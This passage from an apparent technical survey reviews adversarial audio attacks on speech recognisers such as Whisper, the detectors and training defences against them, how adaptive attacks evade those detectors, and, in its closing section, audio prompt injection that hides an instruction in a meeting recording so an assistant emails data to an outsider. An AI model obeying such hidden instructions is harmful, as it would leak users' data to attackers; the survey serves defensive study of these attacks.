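Transforming the audio also adds transcription errors to recordings that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority. On Whisper, the three defences in the table add between 14 and 20 word errors per thousand words of clean audiobook speech. That may be acceptable for a voice assistant that can open doors, since the defences block attacks that anyone could make with published code. It is probably not acceptable for a captioning service, where a false command would do less harm.

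The evidence mostly suggests that these defences help modestly against an attacker who knows about them. The attacker needs more computing time and a perturbation roughly 10 to 15 dB louder. The extra loudness matters only if somebody is listening, and a person may never hear a doctored file sent straight to a transcription service.

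## Defences that detect adversarial audio

A service that suspects an attack can refuse the recording, ask the speaker to repeat the request or pass it to a person. This is easier than working out what the speaker really said. In one test in *WaveGuard*, filtering the audio changed the transcript from the hidden command "browse to evil dot com" to "srown to withe cot gom". The new transcript is unusable, but the same filter rarely changes the transcript of ordinary speech so much, so the change is good evidence of an attack.

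However, a detector also rejects some ordinary recordings. Such a false alarm can lose the speaker's whole request, whereas a slightly wrong repair to the audio loses only a word or two.

### Misses and false alarms

Most detectors give each recording a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial recordings that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary recordings that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

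The AUC does not reflect how rare attacks are. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those but flags 5% of ordinary recordings. In a million recordings, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Few published tests could measure such a low rate. Many use about 100 ordinary recordings, and a detector that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary speech would produce no false alarms in about one in 20 such tests.

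### Comparing a part with the whole

Yang and colleagues base their detector on temporal dependency, which is how each moment of speech relates to the moments around it. The detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. For one ordinary recording, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an attacked recording, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" and the first half gave "he goes cancer". The attacker tuned the perturbation on the complete recording, and DeepSpeech's network carries information both forwards and backwards, so removing the second half also disturbs the letters before the cut.

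Yang and colleagues tested this method on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on audiobook speech, compared with 0.712 and 0.645 for a small network trained to recognise attacks from the audio itself. The method also flagged all the *CommanderSong* examples they had. They didn't try it on one-second commands, which are too short to split usefully.

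They then attacked their own detector. Altering only the first half of the recording succeeded 2% of the time, and preparing the two halves separately and joining them failed. A third attack worked better by minimising the loss of the target phrase on the whole recording plus the loss of the start of that phrase on the first half. If the attacker knew where the service would cut the recording, the detector's AUC fell to 0.61. When the service cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.89, and they concluded that cutting at random made the detector robust.

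*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined 13 published defences, overturned this conclusion. The attack had no limit on loudness, so it should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. Its low success rate therefore suggested a mistake in the attack. The researchers wrote their own version with the same loss, and pushed the transcript of the first part towards the start of the *target*. Pushing it towards the start of whatever the recogniser currently outputs would make the two goals conflict during the search.

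An attack optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once made the recogniser output the target phrase every time, and the random-cut detector missed every attempt. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector, an increase of about 1 dB. The detector therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. The code for the original attack was never released, so we don't know what went wrong with it.

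### Comparing before and after a distortion

*WaveGuard* transcribes both the recording $x$ and a distorted copy $g(x)$, and raises an alarm if

$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\ C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where $C$ gives the recogniser's transcript, $t$ is the threshold, and CER is the number of character edits between the two transcripts divided by the length of the longer one.

Its designers tried five distortions. Three of them, downsampling, quantisation and filtering, are kinds that others had used for repair. The fourth reduces the audio to 80 mel bands, which discards the phase (where each wave is in its cycle), and then rebuilds a waveform with an estimated phase. The fifth is linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes each 25-millisecond window by a few coefficients that represent the shape of the vocal tract, and resynthesises the speech from them.

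The tests used 100 Common Voice recordings. Detection accuracy was between 95% and 100% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and both of Qin and colleagues' attacks on Lingvo, including the one built to survive room echo. It was 83% to 92% against a universal perturbation that only causes transcription errors. Such a perturbation leaves much of the original sentence in the transcript, so the distortion has less to change.

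In their adaptive attack, the designers looked for a perturbation that produces the target phrase both before and after the distortion. For the mel and LPC versions, they had to write new code to compute gradients through the distortion, because the straight-through estimator didn't work. The table shows the results on DeepSpeech, with the detector's AUC under this attack in the last column.

| Distortion | Largest change allowed | Perturbation's peak relative to the speech | Target phrase output before distortion | AUC |
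|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 500 | −45 dB | 100% | – |
| Filtering | 500 | −44 dB | 91% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | −37 dB | 100% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | −33 dB | 100% | 0.31 |
| Mel bands | 500 | −29 dB | 34% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | −29 dB | 43% | 0.94 |
| Mel bands | 4,000 | −15 dB | 100% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | −17 dB | 100% | 0.21 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings change less under the distortion than ordinary speech does, so the detector gives them lower suspicion scores.

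The three simple distortions fail against quiet perturbations. Evading the mel version takes a perturbation with a peak about 30 times as high as one that fools the undefended recogniser, and most listeners would notice it. This is the best result here for a detector that compares transcripts, but the defence's own designers ran the attack, as was the case with the early results for temporal dependency. With the peak capped at 500, the attacker often couldn't produce the target phrase even on undistorted audio, although the same optimiser did so every time without the detector. Producing the phrase and evading detection evidently conflicted, and a better search might find quieter perturbations that do both.

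### Comparing different recognisers

If attacks rarely transfer between recognisers, a service can run several and look for disagreement. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed the idea from aircraft software, where engineers run independently written programs together because they are unlikely to share a bug. In one of their examples, a speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker's phrase is "a sight for sore eyes". The version of DeepSpeech under attack output the attacker's phrase, the next version output "I wish you live", and Google's and Amazon's services transcribed the speech correctly.

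The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of the same sound count as agreement. It scores how similar each extra recogniser's transcript is to that of the recogniser it protects, and a classifier uses the scores to decide whether the recording is an attack. With all three extra recognisers, the detector was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 attacks. Three quarters of the attacks were made with Carlini and Wagner's method and the rest with Taori and colleagues'. With only the second version of DeepSpeech as the extra recogniser, accuracy was 99.56%. With only Kaldi, it was less than 80%, because Kaldi made too many mistakes on ordinary speech.

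The false positive rate was 0.04%, or one recording in 2,400. If this held in use, about a fifth of the alarms in the earlier example would be real, instead of 0.2%. But the ordinary recordings were all clean audiobook speech, while 990 of the attacks came from Carlini and Wagner, who had used volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. Recognisers' transcripts probably differ more for volunteers' recordings than for audiobooks even without an attack, which would make the detector look better than it is.

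In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues added noise to 118 ordinary recordings until the noise had four times the energy of the speech. People could still follow the words, but the recognisers made many errors, and the detector flagged more than 90% of the clips. The researchers count these clips as untargeted attacks and the result as a success, but it suggests that the detector could also raise many false alarms when real users speak in very noisy places.

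Nobody had a dependable way to make audio that fooled several recognisers, so Zeng and colleagues simulated it by giving the classifier the similarity scores that such audio would produce. A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled one extra recogniser, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Adding simulated attacks to the training data raised accuracy to 97%, but gave a 3.5% false positive rate. The method cannot detect an attack that fools every recogniser, because the recognisers would then agree.

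Olivier and colleagues have since shown that targeted attacks can partly transfer between recognisers with similar pretraining, so a service is better off combining models with different training histories. An attacker can also optimise against all the models together if their parameters are public. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that detection can also miss commands that sound like the original speech. "Turn on the lights" and "turn off the lights" differ so little that a detector sensitive enough to catch the change would also flag many ordinary recognition errors as attacks.

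### Looking for an uncertain recogniser

Since the quietest attacks win only narrowly, the recogniser's output probabilities should be spread more evenly than for clear speech. Entropy measures this spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a recogniser has four possible symbols. If it assigns them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in one frame, the entropy is about 0.17 using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28. Greedy decoding outputs the first symbol in both cases, so the difference does not appear in the transcript.

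*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) scored each recording by its highest entropy in any frame. The detector fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 ordinary recordings and flagged recordings with improbable scores as attacks, so it needed no examples of attacks. The AUC was between 0.978 and 0.998 across four types of network and two perturbation sizes. Three of the networks were designed to estimate their own uncertainty, but the plain one did about as well on this measure. The recogniser handled only sequences of spoken digits, and the paper reports no attack designed to evade the detector.

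In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) extended the idea to full speech recognition, with three modern designs and recordings in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. They tried several measures of the output probabilities. The best simple measure is the median probability over all symbols in each frame, averaged over the recording. In the four-symbol example, the median is 0.01 in the confident frame and 0.25 in the uncertain one.

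With this measure, the mean AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.99 on clean speech and 0.97 on noisy speech. Temporal dependency, tested on the same recordings, scored 0.95 and 0.93. The new detector adds only about 20 milliseconds per recording. It classified 92% of recordings correctly with the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 1%. At that false positive rate, however, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real if one recording in 10,000 were an attack.

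It did much worse against attacks that only cause errors. When Pizarro and colleagues set the threshold to catch at least half of these attacks, it also flagged 49% of clean speech on average. A small neural network trained on all the measures reduced this to 15%.

To evade the detector, Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's loss for any difference between the recording's score and the average score of ordinary speech. The detector's accuracy fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, and their most resistant version of it reached only 60%. The attacks still produced the target phrase almost every time, but the perturbations were 19 to 40 dB louder than before. When they tried settings that kept the perturbations quieter, the detector caught most of the attacks.

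They therefore added another check, which removes noise from the recording and compares the transcripts before and after, much as *WaveGuard* does. This check separated the loud adaptive attacks from clean speech with 88% to 97% accuracy, depending on which classifier the attack was built to evade. But those attacks were designed to evade only the uncertainty check, and the combined defence has not yet been tested against attacks designed to evade both.

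### Why evasion costs something

A detector narrows the attacker's choice of perturbations, because each one must evade the detector as well as produce the target phrase. The quietest perturbation that does both is at least as loud as the quietest one that would work without a detector. If the attacker limits the loudness, some recordings may have no usable perturbation left, in which case the attack fails more often.

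How much louder the perturbation must be to evade a detector depends on how much evading it conflicts with fooling the recogniser. To pass the temporal-dependency check, the attacker only has to make a slightly shorter recording transcribe as the start of the same phrase, which adds about 1 dB. An uncertainty detector forces the attacker to make the target output clearly the most probable in most frames, whereas the quietest attacks make it only narrowly so. The mel version of *WaveGuard* forces the perturbation into features that also carry the speech, where it is hard to keep small. The measured increases in loudness are only upper limits, because a later attack may evade the same detector with a quieter perturbation.

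### Whisper and other recent recognisers

Fewer tests cover current systems. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes a detector that runs one recogniser at several numerical precisions (bits per value) and compares the transcripts. Changing the precision changes the rounding errors, which may be enough to alter the transcript if the attacker's text scored only slightly above the alternatives. The paper states that all existing detectors remain vulnerable to attackers who include the detector in their optimisation, and reports that combining its method with other defences disrupts such attacks.

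A result on images is a reason to be cautious about that claim. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack on a similar defence, in which three image classifiers of different precision vote on the label. The attack averaged the three models' probabilities and ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the result, which cut accuracy to 1.5%. Speech may be harder to attack this way, since the attacker has to control a whole sentence.

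Liao and colleagues tested a voting version of PVP on Whisper. Their altered speech, prepared on the small model, caused a 53% word error rate on the undefended large model and still worked when voting was added. This is evidence against voting as a way to recover the correct transcript, but it doesn't show whether the transcripts at different precisions disagreed enough to reveal the attack. For audio-language models, Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that a detector based on the model's attention caught only 69% of attacks designed to evade it.

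The prefixes that mute Whisper would probably get past two of the four kinds of detector without extra effort from the attacker. A prefix that silences the whole recording should also silence the first half, so a temporal-dependency check would compare two empty transcripts and find that they match. The attacker also trains the prefix to make the end-of-text token as probable as possible, so a detector that looks for uncertainty in Whisper's output may miss it.

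Comparing transcripts before and after a distortion should work much better. In Liao and colleagues' tests, *WaveGuard*'s transformations restored most of the muted speech, so the two transcripts would have had almost nothing in common. Using a second recogniser should also expose the attack, unless the attacker has designed the prefix to work on both. To catch muting alone, a service may only need to flag recordings that clearly contain speech but produce no text.

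## Making the recogniser itself harder to fool

The defences described so far alter or inspect the audio but leave the recogniser unchanged. Developers can also train the recogniser so that small changes to the sound no longer affect the transcript. They already train recognisers to cope with traffic, cheap microphones and unfamiliar accents, and this training might also protect against attackers. Whisper is a good test of this idea because OpenAI relied on large, varied training data to make it robust.

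### Average noise and the worst case

Robustness to ordinary noise is an average over noise that has nothing to do with the model. Robustness to attack depends on the most damaging perturbation of a given size. If $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss on the correct transcript $y$, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

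These can be very far apart because a recording has so many samples. Suppose a score inside the model is a weighted sum of the samples. An attacker moves every sample in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up. Random noise lowers the score at some samples and raises it at others, so most of its effects cancel. With the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip, the attacker moves the score about $\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 283$ times as far as typical noise of the same energy. The noise would have to be 49 dB louder to have the same effect. Real recognisers aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide to the gap.

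### Whisper in 2022

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measured both quantities on the first versions of Whisper. They used 75 clips of audiobook speech for untargeted attacks but only 17 for targeted ones, which take much longer to prepare. For comparison, they also attacked a recogniser trained only on audiobooks, from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. The table gives word error rates for this recogniser and the five multilingual versions of Whisper.

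| Model | Clean speech | White noise at 0 dB SNR | Untargeted attack at 40 dB SNR | Chosen sentence output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89% | 63% | 17 of 17 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93% | 96% | 14 of 17 |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 78% | 80% | 13 of 17 |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52% | 62% | 9 of 17 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 37% | 39% | 11 of 17 |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 33% | 34% | 14 of 17 |

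Whisper small is the closest match to the SpeechBrain model in size and accuracy. White noise as loud as the speech hurt Whisper small far less than the SpeechBrain model, but the attack hurt both about equally. Varied training data therefore seems to have helped against average noise but not against the worst case. For every version of Whisper, the attack did about as much damage as the white noise or more, using a ten-thousandth of the energy.

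At 40 dB, the attack raised the word error rate by 32.5 points on the largest model and 90.3 points on the smallest, according to the paper's table, though its text gives a range of 35 to 89. Larger models resisted the attack better, but an error rate of 34% still makes a transcript nearly useless.

For the targeted attack, Olivier and Raj used the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Carlini and Wagner's method had trouble with Whisper because the first token was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the loss. The attack then succeeded on 9 to 14 of the 17 clips for the multilingual models and 13 to 17 for the English-only ones. One clip changes the success rate by about 6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Olivier and Raj say they counted only perturbations with an SNR above 30 dB, but the average for the large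 model was 26.6 dB, so they can't have applied this rule throughout.

They also found a weakness specific to multilingual models. If the language isn't specified, Whisper first picks one from a fixed list, and this step is about as easy to attack as an image classifier. In 30 steps and at an SNR of 45 dB, the attack made the medium model choose the wrong language, and the transcript became a mostly meaningless mixture of the two languages. The word error rate exceeded 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and rose by 16 to 60 points on English and Italian. A universal version, trained on only 70 sentences, added 20 to 40 points. This test used 100 clips per language, so it is stronger evidence than the targeted result. A service that knows its users' language can avoid the problem by setting the language in advance.

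### Later measurements

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of recognisers, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. The table shows how many points each condition added to the word error rate on English speech. The first column covers noise, echo, accents, sound effects and similar conditions. Its figures give more weight to errors on easier audio, so they aren't on the same scale as those in the other two columns. The attacks had signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB.

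| Model | Ordinary conditions (weighted) | Universal perturbation | Perturbation tailored to each clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet (transducer) | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

The model that performed worst under ordinary conditions performed best against tailored attacks. Shah and colleagues also found that the amount of training data had only a small effect on robustness, while larger models tended to be more robust. They conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to attack, but this holds only for tailored perturbations, since both versions of Whisper in the table did better than the wav2vec models against universal ones.

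Rankings like these also depend on the attack. Shah and colleagues found CTC models more resistant than encoder-decoder models, whereas *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports the opposite for models trained on the same data. In that comparison, transformers resisted an untargeted gradient attack better than older recurrent networks, but were easier to control with Carlini and Wagner's method. A model can look robust merely because its gradients are hard for one attack to use.

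The best evidence that training recognisers to handle ordinary noise helps against attacks comes from Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*. They trained four recognisers with and without added background noise, echo and changes of speed, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack 300 times on each version. The extra training cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 74% on one encoder-decoder model and from 98% to 96% on another. It also raised the peaks of the successful perturbations on these two models by 3 to 4 dB. On the other two recognisers, the attack still succeeded every time.

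Pizzi and colleagues recommend noisy training as standard practice. The advice is sensible because the training also improves transcription of noisy speech, but 3 or 4 dB is a small obstacle for an attacker. The two models that gained the most robustness to ordinary noise also gained the most robustness to attacks, so the two are probably related, though only weakly.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training aims at the worst case directly. The developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

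$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on one training recording. The outer minimisation adjusts the model to transcribe the attacked recording correctly. The adjusted model has new weaknesses, so the developer has to attack it again at the next step.

Adversarial training takes roughly 50 times as long as ordinary training if each attack takes 50 gradient steps. On Whisper medium, Olivier and Raj's 200-step untargeted attack took about two minutes per clip on one data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a single pass through a small training set of 10,000 clips would take about two weeks.

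Early adversarial training used single-step attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, reports that a group led by Sun combined this training with a second technique and cut the word error rate by 23% on a standard speech benchmark. The survey warns that adversarial training may not help against unfamiliar attacks. Single-step attacks are also weak ones to train against, since Carlini and Wagner couldn't use one to make a recogniser output a chosen phrase.

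In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) trained a recogniser on recorded talks for five epochs (passes through the data), then for five more with occasional single-step attacks mixed in. Under attack, its word error rate was 57% to 65%, compared with about 90% for the baseline. It also did slightly better than the baseline on ordinary speech.

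However, the baseline was a different network with nearly four times as many parameters, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. The test attack was also single-step, like the training attacks, and it altered the mel features rather than the audio. An attacker would still have to find a sound that produces the altered features.

Recent results look much better. In 2026, Liao and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training on Whisper small. The basic gradient attack caused a 61% word error rate on the original model but only 8% to 10% on the hardened models. Under the strongest attack that adds a signal to the recording, the error rate fell from 79% to between 30% and 39%. The error rate on clean speech rose by only about one percentage point.

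But the researchers prepared all these attacks using the original Whisper small and then played the same audio to the hardened models. The results show that adversarial training blocks audio made for the public model, which is useful to a service that keeps its hardened version private. They don't cover the worst case, an attack aimed at the hardened model's own parameters, which would probably do more damage.

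Another way to change training is to have the recogniser learn several tasks at once. *Hear No Evil* (2022) reports that combining different types of task works best against targeted attacks, but that the way developers use the model after training can undermine the benefit.

### Training on random noise instead

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, decided against adversarial training because it needs careful tuning and can fail against attacks not included in training. They trained with random noise instead, which takes almost no computation to generate, and in some tests also added noise to each recording before transcription. They then ran Qin and colleagues' masked attack.

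On DeepSpeech 2, these measures raised the error rate against the attacker's target sentence from 5% to more than 80%, so the attack mostly failed to produce it. On a transformer, the rate rose only from 4% to between 13% and 26%. Both recognisers still got almost every word the speaker had said wrong.

Żelasko and colleagues recovered more speech by putting a vocoder in front of the recogniser to rebuild the recording from its mel features. With the noise-trained transformer, this reduced the word error rate under attack from about 100% to 16%, compared with 5% on clean speech. When the attack took the vocoder into account, which they tried only on DeepSpeech 2, the error rate returned to 98%. The recogniser still didn't output the attacker's sentence, but it might have after a longer search, since this one had at most 125 steps and Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000.

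### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it makes many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. For a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the average level of the noise, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the original and of the attacked recording are statistically almost the same, so the vote should come out the same way.

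This vote fails on whole sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They took the vote word by word instead, using ROVER, a program that NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts by the timing of their words and keeps the most common word at each position. If three copies give "turn of the kitchen lights", "torn off the kitchen lights" and "turn off the chicken lights", the vote gives "turn off the kitchen lights", even though each transcript has an error.

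On DeepSpeech 2, noise of 0.01 raised the word error rate from 9.7% to 27%. Sentence voting over 100 copies left it at 27%, and word voting over 16 copies reduced it to 20%. Also fine-tuning the recogniser on noisy speech lowered it to 9%, so at this noise level the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean speech.

Olivier and Raj attacked the smoothed recogniser on 100 recordings with full knowledge of the defence, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy passes. The attacker could make the perturbation as loud as necessary, so the useful measure is how loud it had to be for the attack to succeed.

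| Defence on DeepSpeech 2 | Word error rate without an attack | SNR of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing at 0.01, with fine-tuning | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing at 0.02, with fine-tuning | 14% | 8 dB |
| Smoothing at 0.02, speech enhancement instead of fine-tuning | 31% | 5 dB |

At the lower noise level, smoothing was only 2 dB better than MP3 compression against this attack. At the higher level, the attacker needed a perturbation at 8 dB, which is about nine times the amplitude required without a defence and which most people would hear. Smoothing had a clearer advantage over MP3 against untargeted attacks, which reached a 100% error rate at 25 dB with no defence, 20 dB with MP3 and 10 to 15 dB with smoothing.

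In 2022, Olivier and Raj briefly tried smoothing on Whisper base. With noise of 0.02, the word error rate under the 40 dB attack fell from 80.4% to 21.4%, but the rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. With noise of 0.03, the rates rose to 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech, because the noise itself now caused most of the errors. They don't mention averaging the gradient over the noise in this test, so an attack that did so might do more damage.

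### What smoothing guarantees

Smoothing differs from the other defences in this literature in that it comes with a proof. Take a two-way decision, such as whether a recording contains a certain command. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives one answer, no perturbation with a total size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared samples.

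The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two answers, with the attacker pushing the recording straight towards it. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the recording is $1.28\sigma$ from that boundary. Any shorter push leaves more than half of the copies on that side.

With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 90% agreement, the radius is $0.02 \times 1.2816 \approx 0.0256$. An attacker who spreads this evenly over the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip can change each by

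$$\frac{0.0256}{\sqrt{80{,}000}} \times 32{,}768 \approx 3$$

steps on the 16-bit scale, while the defence's own noise averages 655 steps. For speech with an average level of 1,000, a perturbation of 3 steps has an SNR of about 50 dB. The 40 dB attack on Whisper would average 10 steps on such speech, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Even 99.9% agreement would raise the limit only to about 7 steps. The protection that Olivier and Raj measured therefore goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

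Their 2021 paper extends the proof to transcripts by reducing each one to a two-way decision, whether or not it is within some word error rate of a given sentence. If noisy copies usually give a transcript that close, they will still do so more than half the time after a small enough perturbation. The guarantee allows for a few wrong words, and one wrong word can turn "off" into "on". It applies to the transcript of a single noisy copy, not to the result of the word vote, and it doesn't ensure that the sentence was correct in the first place.

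Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, either. If all 16 of 16 copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 65%, and the radius at 65% is less than a third of the radius at 90%. Olivier and Raj estimate that a useful certificate would take thousands of passes through the recogniser for each recording, which is impractical for large models.

The proof also covers only attacks that add a signal to the recording, with the signal's size measured by its total energy. It doesn't apply to an attack that resynthesises the speech, or to a prefix that mutes Whisper, because the prefix pushes the speech later in the file.

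### Altering the speech features

Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack of June 2026 resynthesises speech from altered features, and it got past AudioPure and other transformations. The features come from WavLM, a public network, and the attacker may change them by at most 10% of their overall size. Fifty steps of gradient descent make Whisper small unlikely to produce the correct transcript. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the features and extra high-frequency sound, which listeners might notice. Volunteers who heard the altered clips without the originals found no significant distortion in 92% of them.

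The attack caused a 75% word error rate on the original Whisper small and 67% to 71% on the four adversarially trained versions. Training those four versions to withstand perturbations of the waveform hardly helped against altered features. The inner maximisation in adversarial training searches only the kinds of change that the developer allows.

This result is stronger evidence than the same paper's good figures for adversarial training, because the attack succeeded without access to the hardened models. The audio also worked on recognisers of a different design, causing error rates of 40% on a HuBERT model and 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 model.

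Liao and colleagues then played altered versions of 100 sentences, spoken by three people, through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way. They used one indoor set-up and describe the test as preliminary. The method also only causes errors, and the attacker has to supply the whole recording, so it doesn't work on somebody else's live speech.

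Developers could include altered features in adversarial training. Liao and colleagues suggest defences of this kind but didn't test any. Each altered clip took them about 10 seconds to make on one graphics card, so 10,000 clips would take about 28 hours, which makes a small-scale experiment practical.

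## From false transcripts to false instructions

Most of the attacks described so far produce a wrong transcript, which does harm only when a person or program relies on it. An assistant built on a language model can answer questions about a recording, and some can also search the web or send email. An attacker who controls the audio can then try to control what the assistant says or does.

### Three attacks on one meeting

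Suppose a user uploads a recording of a meeting and asks an assistant for a summary. In the meeting, a manager approves a payment of £5,000 to a supplier. The assistant can send email from the user's account.

An attacker could alter the recording so that a recogniser transcribes the manager's "five thousand" as "fifty thousand". The language model then accurately summarises a false transcript, and the user reads the wrong amount. With *GhostPrefix*, Liu and colleagues got a false cancellation into a meeting summary this way.

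The attacker could instead hide an instruction for the assistant in the recording, for example to email the summary to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in data that a user gives to a model. The summary may still be entirely correct. Chen and colleagues, who published experiments on such attacks in 2026, point out that the attacker could be a participant in an online meeting who sends the sound through their own audio feed.

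A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Because the user is the attacker, they have little reason to make the sound hard to hear.

Researchers define the usual names for these attacks differently. Chen and colleagues call a jailbreak "direct" prompt injection and the third party's attack "indirect". In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) call an injection direct if it arrives in a file the user supplies, and indirect if the assistant fetches it from a website or an inbox. An instruction hidden in the meeting recording is therefore indirect by the first definition and direct by the second. It is clearer to classify the attacks by who the attacker is.

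A false transcript and a prompt injection can also be the same attack, depending on which part of the system goes wrong. The table shows this for a cascade, where a recogniser passes text to a language model.

| What the recording contains | Recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden change to the sum of money | Writes words nobody said | Summarises them correctly |
| An instruction that somebody says aloud | Transcribes it correctly | Follows it by mistake |
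| A hidden sound that transcribes as an instruction | Writes words nobody said | Follows them by mistake |

The attack by Liu and colleagues, which inserted "Give me a wrong answer" into a voice assistant's transcript, belongs in the last row. The middle row matters for defence because an instruction spoken aloud involves no adversarial audio, so even a recogniser that nobody could fool would pass it on.

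### What changes for the attacker

Researchers can count the errors in a transcript because a recording has roughly one correct version. No measure like the word error rate works for summaries of a meeting, because a meeting can have many good summaries that share few words. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, partly because these models have no single well-defined task to secure.

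Some defences depend on each recording having one correct output. *WaveGuard* flags audio if mild distortion changes the transcript a lot, but an assistant may word its summary differently each time even when nobody has tampered with the audio. A service could still run the check on a separate transcript, though this would miss an attack that affects only the assistant.

Success is also harder to measure. Carlini and Wagner required the transcript to match the target phrase character for character. Chen and colleagues report how often the attacker's text appears word for word in the response and how often the model behaves as the attacker intended, according to three other language models. The two figures can differ because some models repeated a planted falsehood and then corrected it in later replies, so the text matched but the attack didn't really work.

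Papers use the term "attack success rate" for both measures. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it for targeted adversarial audio as the share of recordings that produce the target output, and for jailbreaks as the share of responses that get past a safety rule. A rate of 90% under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under the other. An action, such as sending an email to the attacker's address, is easier to check than an answer because the assistant either did it or didn't.

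The attacker also controls less of the input. Carlini and Wagner's attacker supplied everything DeepSpeech received, but an assistant receives the recording together with its developer's instructions, the user's request and often the earlier conversation. Attackers who used universal prefixes already had less control, because they added the prefixes to speech they had never heard. In the meeting example, the attacker may instead control the whole recording but can't see what the user will ask about it.

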